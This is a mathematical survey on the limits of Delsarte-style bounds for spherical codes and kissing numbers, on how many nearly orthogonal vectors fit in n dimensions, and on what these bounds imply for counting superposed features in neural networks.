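V then limits the mass above s. For any p > 0, weighting f(t) by e^(npt) multiplies the mass at t > s by at least e^(nps). Plancherel's theorem, which relates the size of a function to that of its transform, bounds the weighted mass by the values of T on the vertical line with real part p. The share of the mass above s is therefore at most about e^(n(m(p) − ps)), where m(p) is the largest value of V on that line. This share has to exceed one half, but it would be exponentially small if m(p) were below ps for some p. On each vertical line, V is largest on the real axis, where it is convex and starts from V(0) = 0. A certificate therefore requires the slope of V at 0 to be at least s. A larger r raises the coefficient ceiling and therefore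 the slope, and the smallest r that makes the slope at least s is the lower bound on the rate.

The formula comes from solving the obstacle problem. V touches the ceilings only on the imaginary axis, where it meets the mass ceiling for |q| ≤ κK/π and the coefficient ceiling for |q| ≥ K/π. It touches neither in the two gaps between, so κ is the ratio of a gap's inner endpoint to its outer one. The derivative of V contains the square root of a degree-four polynomial whose zeros are the endpoints of the gaps, so integrating it gives elliptic integrals. The slope of V at 0 is (K − E)/(κK), which is the formula for s. In the rate, the terms ½ + ½ ln(K/π) equal −Θ at the outer end of a gap, and the remaining terms are the value of V there.

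### The best certificates

For the upper half, Salmon optimised OpenAI's moving-subspace certificates over all levels of the hierarchy at once. At each level, the certificate depends on row lengths a₁ > b₁ > a₂ > …, where the a's belong to the surrounding spaces and the b's to the subspace. The largest eigenvalue, which must exceed s, is an average over the a's with positive weights.

These weights form a probability distribution on the points x = a(1 + a), and the average is of √(4x/(1 + 4x)) over this distribution. The distribution also determines the b's. If the point x_ℓ has weight R_ℓ, then the sum over ℓ of R_ℓ/(z − x_ℓ), as a function of z, has exactly one zero between each pair of neighbouring points. That zero is b(1 + b), where b lies between the two corresponding a's. Choosing row lengths is therefore the same as choosing a distribution. The eigenvalue condition is linear in the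 distribution and the rate is convex in it, so any local minimum of the rate is a global minimum.

The optimal distribution has infinitely many points. Translated back into row lengths, with τ = πK′/K, it is

a₁, b₁, a₂, b₂, … = 1/(e^τ − 1), 1/(e^(2τ) − 1), 1/(e^(3τ) − 1), 1/(e^(4τ) − 1), …

Salmon reached this solution by treating the row lengths as the average numbers of quanta in a set of quantum oscillators, and the expressions are those in Planck's formula. With H(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u ln u as before, the rate is the alternating sum H(a₁) − H(b₁) + H(a₂) − H(b₂) + …. For the kissing number τ is about 2.489, the first four lengths are 0.0905, 0.0069, 0.0006 and 0.00005, and the sum begins

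0.3120 − 0.0415 + 0.0048 − 0.0005 + 0.0001 = 0.2749.

Each term is about a tenth of the one before, which is why the first two levels of the hierarchy already came so close to the exact rate. The sum's closed form is the same elliptic expression as in the lower half of the proof, so the two halves give the same value.

Since the hierarchy contains the reduction to a cap as a limiting case, that reduction cannot improve the exact rate at any threshold.

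The binary formula has the same ingredients. At the relative distances

½ − E/π and ½ − (E − κ′²K)/(πκ)

the rates are ½ + B/ln 2 and ½ − B/ln 2 bits, where B = ¼ ln κ + κ′²KK′/(2π). So the distances come in pairs whose rates add up to exactly one bit, and the two branches meet at ½ − 1/π. For δ = 0.25 the rate is 0.3496 bits, compared with 0.3537 from the better of the 1977 bounds. The theorem also answers a question of Barg's about the quantum-channel method of Alrabiah and Guruswami. The best bounds from that method, over all channels of the kind they consider, converge to the same binary rate and never fall below it.

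Salmon worked on the proof with several AI models. Salmon and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol derived the upper bounds together. Anthropic's Opus 5.5, with light direction from Salmon, recast the lower-bound half as an obstacle problem.

### The program's limit and the true size of codes

By this theorem, no certificate of Delsarte's kind can lower the exponent further. Better polynomials can still improve the bound in a particular dimension, but only by factors that do not affect the rate. For the kissing number in 1,000 dimensions, the exact rate of Delsarte's upper bound corresponds to about 10¹¹⁹ and the rate of the greedy lower bound to about 10⁶², and Delsarte's inequalities cannot close that gap.

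The theorem concerns the strength of Delsarte's inequalities, not the existence of codes with rate 0.2749. The true rate at s = 0.5 may be anywhere from 0.1438 to 0.2749. For ball packings, Torquato and Stillinger's conjecture would make the true exponent equal to the program's limit, but dual solutions that reach this limit have to be complicated. In the families that Vanoni and colleagues examined, solutions with a fixed number of peaks and gaps never improve on 2^(−0.7786n), while an explicit family whose number of peaks grows like n/4 reaches 2^(−0.6226n). They prove that solutions with the optimal exponent exist but have no comparable formula for them.

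Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Épi*, used an autonomous AI research agent to construct exact solutions of the dual program in dimensions 9, 10, 11 and 13. Each solution gives a lower limit on the bounds that Cohn–Elkies certificates can prove. In dimensions 10 and 11, this limit is larger than an upper bound on the packing density already proved by other methods, so the program cannot give the true density there. This does not settle the exponent, because even if the program's bound exceeded the true density in every dimension, the two could differ by only a lower-order factor.

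### A smaller exponent for lattices and average contacts

Some questions about touching balls have a smaller exponent than the kissing number does. In October 2026 Scott Duke Kominers proved, as Salmon reports, that the rate is at most

½ ln(2e/π) = 0.27421 nats per dimension

for two quantities: the kissing number of a lattice packing, and the average number of contacts per ball in a finite packing of equal balls. Kominers used the functions from OpenAI's packing proof.

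Such a function also limits the average number of contacts per ball. Let the centres of N equal balls be at least 1 apart, so that two balls touch when their centres are exactly 1 apart. Take a positive-definite function f that is at most 0 from distance 1 onwards and equals −m at distance 1, with m > 0. Because f is positive definite, its sum over all ordered pairs of centres cannot be negative. Pairing each centre with itself contributes Nf(0), each contact contributes −2m, and all other pairs contribute at most 0. The average number of contacts per ball is therefore at most f(0)/m. For the functions in the packing proof, this ratio grows like vRⁿ with R = √n/π, that is, like (2e/π)^(n/2).

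In a lattice packing every ball has the same number of contacts, so the average is the kissing number of the lattice. The argument does not bound the number of contacts of a single ball. If N balls touch a central ball but not each other, the central ball has N contacts and every other ball has one, so the average is below 2 however large N is.

The number 0.27421 had a second meaning even before Salmon's theorem. Cohn and Zhao's construction turns a certificate for codes at 60° into one for packings and multiplies the bound by 2^(−n). Since no packing certificate gives a rate below −0.41894, no certificate for kissing numbers can give one below

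0.69315 − 0.41894 = 0.27421.

OpenAI's second level had lowered the upper estimate to 0.27491, so the rate of Delsarte's bound was already known to within 0.0007. Salmon's value of 0.27490 lies near the top of that range. Kominers's bound is therefore smaller than any bound on the kissing number that Delsarte's program can give, but only by a factor of about 2 in 1,000 dimensions.

Kominers's argument applies only to equal balls, because touching balls of different sizes have their centres at different distances. For balls of arbitrary sizes, the average number of contacts is at most twice the kissing number, which gives the exponent 0.27490. Bockhaus and Glazyrin's method gives another proof of this simple bound.

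### Beyond pairs of points

To lower the exponent for general codes, a proof has to use information beyond the inner products of pairs of points. The obvious candidates are constraints on triples of points. *Optimization hierarchies for extremal geometry through complete positivity* (2026) describes how the hierarchies of de Laat and Vallentin (2015) and of de Laat, Machado, Oliveira and Vallentin (2022) later extended these constraints to larger groups of points.

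*Nonexistence of strongly regular graphs via multipoint spherical semidefinite bounds* (2026) sets out the k-point version. It assigns a positive-definite function of two further points x and y to each reference set Q of at most k − 2 code points. The sum of each function over all code points x and y is nonnegative, so the total over all reference sets is too. The terms of this total can be grouped by the set of points that occur in them. If each single point contributes at most b, each pair at most −2, and each larger set at most 0, then the code has at most 1 + b points, by the same count as for triples. When k = 2, the only reference set is empty and the method reduces to Delsarte's, while k = 3 gives the bounds from triples.

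Allowing more reference points can only improve the best bound, so the rate of the three-point bound is at most Delsarte's. It is unknown whether it is strictly smaller. Salmon's proof of the lower bound does not extend to three-point certificates, because it requires the certificate to be a function of one inner product, with nonnegative coefficients.

The moving-subspace construction uses the same harmonics as the three-point bounds, but its certificates are functions of one inner product. This made an asymptotic formula possible, but it also means that Salmon's limit applies to the construction. Nobody has yet found a family of three-point certificates that gives an exponential improvement.

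## How many nearly orthogonal vectors fit in n dimensions

At most n unit vectors in n-dimensional space can be mutually orthogonal. Many more fit if we allow a small coherence ε, the largest absolute inner product between distinct vectors. At ε = 0.1, the angle between any two vectors is from 84.3° to 95.7°. Spherical codes limit inner products only from above, but their bounds also apply to sets with small coherence, with the same rates.

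### Adding the negatives

Take N unit vectors with coherence at most ε < 1 and add the negative of each. Any two of the resulting 2N vectors have an inner product between −ε and ε, or exactly −1. They form a spherical code with threshold ε, so

N ≤ A(n, ε)/2.

At ε = 0 this gives N ≤ n, which is exact.

The greedy argument also works here. Each chosen vector x now excludes two caps, one around x and one around −x. When no further vector fits, the 2N caps cover the sphere, so N ≥ 1/(2σ(θ)), where ε = cos θ. The factor 2 does not affect the rate, which is still at least −½ ln(1 − ε²).

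In a given dimension, the two-sided condition can help by much more than a factor of 2. A code is antipodal if it contains the negative of each of its points, and such a code amounts to a set of lines through the centre. Anstreicher (2002), in *Improved Linear Programming Bounds for Antipodal Spherical Codes*, used the fact that the sums ΣGₖ vanish for these codes whenever k is odd. A certificate then needs only even powers of t, and it has to be at most 0 only between −ε and ε. The quadratic t² − ε² is the simplest example. The next one, t²(t² − ε²), has f₀ = 3/(n(n + 2)) − ε²/n and proves

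N ≤ n(n + 2)(1 − ε²) / (3 − (n + 2)ε²) for ε² < 3/(n + 2).

At ε = ½ this bound limits N to 12, 36, 63 and 120 in dimensions 4, 6, 7 and 8. Adding each vector's opposite doubles these to 24, 72, 126 and 240, the best known kissing numbers. Delsarte's general program gives weaker upper bounds of 82 in six dimensions and 140 in seven. Anstreicher notes that a kissing configuration with more than 72 points in six dimensions, or more than 126 in seven, would have to contain a point without its opposite.

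However, certificates that are even functions cannot lower the exponent. The proof of Salmon's lower bound on Delsarte's program requires a fixed share of a certificate's mass to lie above the threshold ε. An even certificate can be positive both above ε and below −ε, so the share above ε is more than a quarter instead of more than a half, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

### Coherence below 1/√n

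For ε below 1/√n, the quadratic certificate limits N to n(1 − ε²)/(1 − nε²). If ε is below 1/n, the limit is less than n + 1, so no set is larger than an orthonormal basis. At ε = 1/n the limit is n + 1, and the corners of a regular simplex reach it. The limit stays proportional to n until ε comes close to 1/√n, and at 0.9/√n it is about 5.3n.

Alon's *Perturbed identity matrices have high rank* proves the same bound using only linear algebra. The N × N matrix of inner products of the vectors has rank at most n, so at most n of its eigenvalues are nonzero. The eigenvalues add up to N, so their squares add up to at least N²/n. The sum of the squared eigenvalues also equals the sum of the squared matrix entries, which is at most N + N(N − 1)ε². So N²/n ≤ N + N(N − 1)ε², which gives the bound.

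### Coherence c/√n

At ε = 1/√n the quadratic bound becomes infinite, and the true maximum does jump. When n is a power of 4, the Kerdock codes give n/2 + 1 orthonormal bases, n²/2 + n vectors in total, such that vectors from different bases have inner product ±1/√n. The quartic certificate gives exactly the same number as an upper bound, which is 525,312 in 1,024 dimensions. Proving the corresponding limit for one-sided codes required constraints on triples of vectors.

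Now let ε = c/√n for a fixed c above 1. The greedy argument then guarantees only a bounded number of vectors, however large n is, because the inner product of two random unit vectors, multiplied by √n, is close to a standard normal variable for large n. At c = 2, each pair of caps covers about 4.6% of the sphere, so the argument guarantees only 22 vectors.

Algebraic constructions do much better. Larsen and Nelson (2016), in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma*, point to one based on Reed–Solomon codes, which are built from polynomials over a finite field. Let q be a prime power and n = q², and label the coordinates by pairs (x, y) of elements of the field with q elements. Each polynomial p of degree below k gives one vector, with entries 1/√q in the q places (x, p(x)) and 0 elsewhere. Two different polynomials agree in at most k − 1 places, so their vectors have an inner product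 of at most (k − 1)/q. There are qᵏ such polynomials, so setting c = k − 1 gives n^((c+1)/2) vectors of coherence at most c/√n.

The upper bound is also a power of n. When inner products are multiplied by √n, the Gegenbauer polynomials approach the Hermite polynomials, which are orthogonal with respect to the normal distribution. An even certificate of degree 2k gives a bound proportional to nᵏ as long as c is below the largest root of the Hermite polynomial of degree k + 1. These roots are 1, 1.73, 2.33 and 2.86 for k = 1, 2, 3 and 4. At c = 2 we can therefore use k = 3, and the polynomial (t² − 4/n)(t² − 1/(3n))² limits N to about 0.3n³, while the Reed–Solomon construction gives n^1.5 vectors.

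### Fixed coherence

If ε stays fixed while n grows, the number of vectors grows exponentially. Alon's rank argument extends to this case. Raise every entry of the matrix of inner products to the k-th power. The diagonal entries remain 1 and the others shrink to at most εᵏ in absolute value, while the rank grows to at most C = C(n + k − 1, k), the number of monomials of degree k in n variables. Applying the earlier rank bound to the new matrix gives

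N ≤ C(1 − ε²ᵏ)/(1 − Cε²ᵏ) whenever Cε²ᵏ < 1.

This is equivalent to a bound that Welch published in 1974. For small fixed ε the condition first holds near k = eε²n, and the bound then has a rate of about 2eε² ln(1/ε). In 2003 Alon stated the result in terms of the dimension: N vectors with coherence ε need at least a constant times

ln N / (ε² ln(1/ε))

dimensions, for ε between 1/√N and ½. *A remark on covering* (2013) gives the equivalent limit N ≤ exp(Cnε² ln(2/ε)), where C is now an unspecified constant. It also applies this limit to covering problems, because the caps around a largest possible set and its negatives leave no part of the sphere uncovered.

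For small ε, the dependence on ε² makes the power argument's rate much lower than Rankin's, which shrinks only like ε/2. With the best choice of k, the power argument gives the lower rate when ε is below about 0.025. But the argument is wasteful, since it works equally well for complex vectors, of which more can fit. Also, at ε = 2/√n it gives a bound only for k ≥ 9, whereas the even certificate of degree 6 already limits N to order n³.

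The 1978 bound has the same form, but its leading term is about an eleventh of what the power argument gives. For small ε, its rate is about (ε²/2) ln(2/ε) + ε²/4. The ratio of this rate to the greedy rate of about ε²/2 is roughly ln(2/ε) + ½, which is 3.5 at ε = 0.1, 5.8 at ε = 0.01 and 8.1 at ε = 0.001.

The 2026 work barely changes this. At ε = 0.1 it lowers the upper rate from 0.017595 to 0.017589 nats per dimension, which reduces the bound on N by 2.5% in 4,096 dimensions. Even that gain is only nominal, because OpenAI's construction attaches harmonics of degree k = bn to each point, and k must be a whole number. The best b at this threshold is about 6 × 10⁻⁶, so k reaches 1 only at around 170,000 dimensions.

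### The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Projecting an orthonormal basis from a larger space can also produce nearly orthogonal vectors. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 states that any N points can be mapped into a space whose dimension is a constant times (ln N)/ε² so that all distances change by a factor of at most 1 + ε. If the points are the origin and N − 1 orthonormal vectors, the images of the vectors, rescaled to length 1, have coherence of order ε. The lemma gives the same kind of guarantee as the greedy argument, with a worse constant.

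For a long time the best lower bound on the dimension in the lemma came from Alon's theorem, and it was smaller than the dimension the lemma gives by a factor of ln(1/ε). Larsen and Nelson removed this factor for all but the smallest ε. They had to use points other than nearly orthogonal vectors, so their result does not remove the factor for those. They took an orthonormal basis together with many normalised sums of 1/(256ε²) basis vectors each. Each sum has inner product 16ε with the basis vectors it contains and 0 with the others. A map that preserves distances well enough keeps these two values apart, so the basis vectors in every sum can be identified from the images of the points. There are so many possible choices of sums that a low-dimensional space cannot hold a distinguishable image of each choice.

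Alon and Klartag (2016), in *Optimal compression of approximate inner products and dimension reduction*, extended the lower bound to every ε ≥ 2/√N by counting the bits needed to store all inner products to within ε. The required dimension is at least a constant times ln(2 + ε²N)/ε². Jain (2026), in *The Sharp Dimension Bound in the Johnson–Lindenstrauss Lemma*, proved that this many dimensions also suffice, up to a constant factor. His proof halves the dimension repeatedly. At each step, a random walk through symmetric matrices finds a map with a smaller error than a random projection would have, and the errors form a convergent series. For ε = c/√n with c large enough, applying the theorem to an orthonormal basis gives a number of vectors proportional to n. This is more than the greedy argument guarantees but, for c above 1, fewer than the Reed–Solomon construction gives.

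Reed–Solomon vectors show why nearly orthogonal sets are not the hardest case for the lemma. With k fixed and q growing, ε²n stays at (k − 1)² while ln N = k ln q grows without limit. These vectors therefore fit into fewer than ln N/ε² dimensions, by a factor of order ln(1/ε), so the logarithm in Alon's bound is necessary when ε is of order 1/√n. No known construction achieves this saving for fixed ε and growing n.

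### Counts at ε = 0.1

In 4,096 dimensions, the greedy rate gives about 9 × 10⁸ vectors and the 1978 rate gives about 2 × 10³¹. The same rates suggest that a billion vectors need at least about 1,180 dimensions and that about 4,120 are enough. These figures omit every factor that grows more slowly than an exponential, and those factors matter a great deal in such dimensions.

The omission is obvious in 768 dimensions, where the greedy rate e^(0.005025n) gives only 47 vectors, although an orthonormal basis has 768. Using the true area of the caps raises the greedy guarantee to about 180, still too low to be useful. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors in a few specific large dimensions*, estimates that a direct application of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma guarantees only 13 vectors in 768 dimensions, even at a coherence of ⅓.

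For the upper side we need a bound that holds at each n. Levenshtein optimised even polynomials too, and they lead to a short formula. Let Pₘ be the Gegenbauer polynomial of degree m in dimension n + 2, let Cₘ = C(n + m − 1, m), and put b = −Pₘ(ε)/Pₘ₋₂(ε). If ε lies between the largest zeros of Pₘ₋₂ and Pₘ, then

N ≤ (1 + b) / (1/Cₘ + b/Cₘ₋₂).

For m = 2 and m = 3 this reduces to the quadratic and quartic bounds. The table compares the resulting limits at ε = 0.1 with the two rates and with explicit sets of vectors.

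| Dimension n | Greedy rate, e^(0.005025n) | An explicit set | Proved upper limit | 1978 rate, e^(0.017595n) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 4 | 33,024 | 155,684 | 90 |
| 768 | 47 | 99,072 | 1.1 × 10¹¹ | 7.4 × 10⁵ |
| 1,024 | 172 | 1,048,576 | 4.6 × 10¹³ | 6.7 × 10⁷ |
| 4,096 | 8.7 × 10⁸ | 4.4 × 10¹² | 1.8 × 10⁴² | 2.0 × 10³¹ |

The set in 256 dimensions comes from a Kerdock code and has coherence 1/16. Three copies of it in separate blocks of coordinates give the set in 768 dimensions. The last two sets consist of Reed–Solomon vectors, the first with q = 32 and k = 4 and the second with q = 64 and k = 7. Both have coherence 0.094.

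In 256 dimensions, the 1978 rate gives 90 vectors, far fewer than the 33,024 that exist. In 4,096 dimensions, the proved limit is still 11 orders of magnitude above the rate's figure. Even so, the proved limits are far tighter than those based on area alone, such as Luisto's count of disjoint caps, which allows 2.5 × 10¹³⁴ vectors in 768 dimensions.

Numerical searches have found much smaller sets than algebraic constructions provide. Luisto compared random vectors, random projections of larger bases, and a method that moves vectors as if they and their negatives repelled one another. His best sets of 8,000 vectors have coherence 0.0823 in 768 dimensions and 0.1604 in 256. The Kerdock set in 256 dimensions has four times as many vectors and less than half the coherence.

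*Optimal universal sets for submodular functions* (2026) gives a search that is guaranteed to succeed but needs more dimensions. The search goes through all vectors with entries ±1/√n in a fixed order and keeps each one that is nearly orthogonal to those already chosen. It finds N vectors whenever n is at least 4 ln N/ε², which is 8,290 dimensions for a billion vectors at ε = 0.1. The greedy argument on the whole sphere, using the true area of the caps, needs about 3,720.

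Reed–Solomon vectors need even fewer dimensions. The polynomials of degree at most 4 over the field with 64 elements, evaluated at 40 of those elements, give 64⁵ vectors, or about 1.07 billion, in 40 · 64 = 2,560 dimensions, with coherence at most 4/40 = 0.1. By the formula above with m = 4, 533 dimensions hold at most 8.9 × 10⁸ vectors with coherence at most 0.1. The smallest dimension that holds a billion is therefore between 534 and 2,560.

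## What the ceiling says about features in a neural network

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into n numbers, called activations, which form a vector in n dimensions. In many open language models n is a few thousand. These models seem to represent far more than n properties of a text, such as its language, its tone or the people it mentions. Interpretability researchers call such properties features. Under the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction, nearly orthogonal to all the others. If so, an upper bound on the number of nearly orthogonal vectors in n dimensions is also an upper bound on the number of features a layer can represent.

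### The superposition hypothesis

*Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) traces the idea to studies of word embeddings. Elhage, Hume and colleagues demonstrated it in small networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). In their model, a feature with value fᵢ adds the vector fᵢwᵢ to the activations, where wᵢ is the feature's direction. A later layer can read the feature by projecting the activations onto wᵢ. If all directions are orthogonal, the projection returns exactly fᵢ. Otherwise it also includes a small contribution from every other active feature, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues call interference.

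In one experiment they trained a network to compress five features into two dimensions and reconstruct them. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept two and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four features as two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it arranged all five as a pentagon. The reconstruction ends with a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and so removes some of the interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out the simplest case, in which two features with values 0 or 1 point in opposite directions along a single dimension. A ReLU reads both correctly unless both are active at once, while the best linear readout leaves half of each feature's variance unexplained.

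Elhage and colleagues argued that superposition could work in large networks because n dimensions hold exp(n) almost orthogonal vectors, citing the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. This is the lower bound from volume with its rate left out, and the rate is small. At ε = 0.1, the greedy argument guarantees growth like e^(0.005n). The bound also doesn't show that the features can be read back. *Math for AI safety* (2026) presents near-orthogonality and the recovery of sparse signals as two separate facts, and Shi and colleagues point out that sums of well-separated directions may not be distinguishable. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, prove a version that includes the readout. If at most k features are active at once, the number of features that a fixed linear map can read may still grow exponentially, but in n/k² instead of n.

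A 2026 blog post, *how much superposition is there*, uses the greedy estimate as if it were the smallest achievable coherence, and on that basis claims that random directions are already close to the best possible arrangement. The estimate gives a coherence that can be achieved, but not the smallest one. The post's example has about 16,000 directions in 768 dimensions, with a nearest neighbour at a cosine of 0.14 on average. Kerdock codes give 99,072 directions in the same space with no cosine above 0.0625.

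### What a packing bound proves

Let M be the largest number of unit vectors in n dimensions with coherence at most ε. If N features of an n-dimensional activation vector have directions with coherence at most ε, then N ≤ M. The proof uses only the directions, so the limit holds for every architecture, training method and data set.

The ceiling also holds if angles are measured with a different inner product. *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the overlaps between learned directions in three language models concentrate near zero under an inner product adapted to the model. Such an inner product is equivalent to a linear change of coordinates in the same n dimensions, so it leaves the ceiling unchanged. The ceiling changes if a feature is spread over several layers or word positions, because n is then the total number of activations involved.

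A handful of close pairs makes almost no difference. Suppose that each feature has, on average, D others that are closer to it than ε allows. By Turán's theorem on graphs, at least N/(1 + D) of the features contain no such pair. This subset must obey the ceiling, and therefore

N ≤ (1 + D)M.

If each feature has 100 close relatives, the limit is 101 times higher. Without a limit on D, N has no limit either, and the ceiling limits only the number of groups of related features. Networks may well form such groups. According to Shi and colleagues, features that often occur together in toy models can end up in clusters or rings, because one then helps to reconstruct the other.

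Some features need more than one direction. Suppose each of N features occupies a space of r dimensions, and any two unit vectors from different spaces have an inner product of at most ε in absolute value. Choosing r orthogonal unit vectors from each space gives rN vectors with coherence at most ε, so N ≤ M/r. The ceiling falls by a factor of r, which does not affect the exponent.

Bounding the average overlap instead of the worst one puts no limit on the number of features. A list that repeats an orthonormal basis of n-dimensional space a thousand times has a mean squared inner product below 1/n over distinct pairs, although it contains only n different directions. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, measured mean squared overlaps in the output matrices of four families of language models, which have one row per token. The overlaps fall roughly as 1/n,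 as they would for evenly spread directions, but this is compatible with any number of features.

The last premise, that feature directions must have small overlap, is less obvious because a network can read a feature with a different vector from the one that writes it. Garg and colleagues start from nearly orthogonal vectors cᵢ, a and b, write feature i with cᵢ + λa and read it with cᵢ + λb. For λ = 3, any two writing vectors have a cosine of about 0.9, and so do any two reading vectors. Yet each reading vector has a small inner product with every writing vector except the one for the same feature.

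Delsarte's argument requires a single set of vectors, but Alon's rank argument also works when the reading and writing vectors differ, because the matrix of inner products between them still has rank at most n. If each reading vector has inner product 1 with its own writing vector and at most ε = 0.1 in absolute value with the others, the rank argument gives a ceiling of 0.127 nats per dimension, much higher than the ceiling of 0.0176 when the reading and writing directions coincide.

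### Comparison with learned dictionaries

The directions in a trained network have to be estimated, usually with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to express each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a long list, called its dictionary. The entries in the dictionary are called latents.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, measured the cosine between each latent and its nearest neighbour in dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 2B, a model with 2,304 dimensions. These cosines are substantially higher than random directions would give, and in some dictionaries between 10 and 100 latents have a neighbour at a cosine above 0.97. In one dictionary of 262,144 latents, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never became active across more than 250 million tokens. Michaud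 and colleagues consider these pairs an artifact of training.

The table below compares random directions with the bounds and with known constructions. The third column gives the typical cosine between a random direction and its nearest neighbour. The fourth gives the lowest coherence the bounds allow for a set of this size. The last column gives the coherence of a known set at least as large, built from Reed–Solomon codes in the last row and Kerdock codes in the others.

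| Directions | Dimensions | Random nearest neighbour | Ruled out below | Known set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 768 | 0.15 | 0.035 | 0.063 |
| 65,536 | 2,304 | 0.09 | 0.020 | 0.031 |
| 262,144 | 2,304 | 0.10 | 0.021 | 0.031 |
| 10¹³ | 8,192 | 0.08 | 0.026 | 0.067 |

The bound is far too high to limit the number of features at the overlaps researchers observe. It falls to 262,144 directions only at a coherence of about 0.021, whereas the measured cosines are well above 0.10. Even at ε = 0.1, the bound in 2,304 dimensions is 6 × 10²⁵. The last row uses the blog post's generous upper estimate of ten trillion concepts, about one for each token in a model's training data, and geometry does not exclude that number either.

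In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) give direct evidence that learned directions have room to spread. They fine-tuned a dictionary of 65,536 latents for Gemma 2 2B with a penalty on overlaps, then adapted the model around it. As the penalty grew, the overlaps fell steadily and accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems did not fall. The overlaps were highest without the penalty, so the features did not tend to become orthogonal by themselves.

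The size of a dictionary and the cosines between its latents are unreliable measures of the network's own features. If a feature varies around a circle, a sparse autoencoder can cover the circle with dozens of latents, each almost parallel to its neighbours. Michaud and colleagues simulated a case where one common feature absorbs latents in this way, and a dictionary of 100 million latents found only 3 million features. They do not know whether this happens in practice, and their toy experiments with features of varying strength suggest that it may not. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) shows in toy models that choosing the wrong number of active latents mixes correlated features and raises the cosines between latents. Part of the overlap observed in real dictionaries may therefore come from the sparse autoencoder rather than the network.

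### How many features are active at once

So far ε has been an observed quantity. We can also ask how small it has to be for a projection to read a feature correctly, and this depends on how many features a single input activates. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) accordingly keeps two numbers apart, the total number of features and the largest number needed to describe any one input. Call the second number k, and let all feature values lie between −1 and 1. Projecting the activations onto wᵢ gives

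fᵢ + Σ fⱼ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩,

where the sum runs over the other active features. Each term is at most ε in absolute value, so the error is at most kε.

The error should stay below ½ so that a feature with value 1 can be told from an absent one. An ε below 1/(2k) guarantees this. The ceiling falls steeply as k grows. For 2,304 dimensions, the even polynomials of the previous section give the following limits.

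| Active features k | Coherence 1/(2k) | Upper limit on the number of features |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1 | 6 × 10²⁵ |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.4 × 10¹² |
| 20 | 0.025 | 3.4 million |
| 50 | 0.01 | 2,993 |
| 121 | 0.0041 | 2,398 |

Miller and colleagues allowed 20 active latents, and a dictionary of 65,536 latents is still below the limit for that number. The dictionary of 262,144 latents that Michaud and colleagues inspected has 121 active on average. At 121, the limit is barely larger than the number of dimensions, so no arrangement of 262,144 directions could have a coherence low enough for this guarantee. For a dictionary of that size, the bound rules out the guarantee for any k above 24. The ceiling therefore rules out a worst-case guarantee from coherence alone at the sparsity of some real dictionaries.

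The errors rarely all have the same sign. If their signs are random and independent, the standard deviation of their sum is at most √k·ε. For k = 121, keeping that below ½ requires only ε ≤ 0.045, which raises the ceiling from 2,398 to about 8 billion. Most overlaps are also much smaller than the largest one. If the mean squared overlap is 1/n, the typical error is about √(k/n), which is 0.23 in this example and does not depend on N. But cancellation is doubtful for related features, which tend to be active together and may have mostly positive overlaps.

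Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, prove results of both kinds for features with values 0 or 1 and a ReLU readout. If all pairs of directions have the same absolute overlap, the readout identifies every set of active features of size up to order √n. This matches the bound kε, since ε cannot be much smaller than 1/√n once features greatly outnumber dimensions. If the active features are random and the directions are evenly spread with low coherence, the readout succeeds with high probability when the number of active features is at most a constant times n/ln N.

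On this view, the practical limit depends more on sparsity and the method of readout than on the packing of directions. Garg and colleagues show that a fixed linear readout that works for every choice of k active features needs a width of nearly k² ln N, while nonlinear decoding can work with a width of about k ln(N/k). Computing with the features is harder than reading them out. The constructions that *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) reviews handle only about n^(3/2) features, or nearly n² with a threshold after each step.
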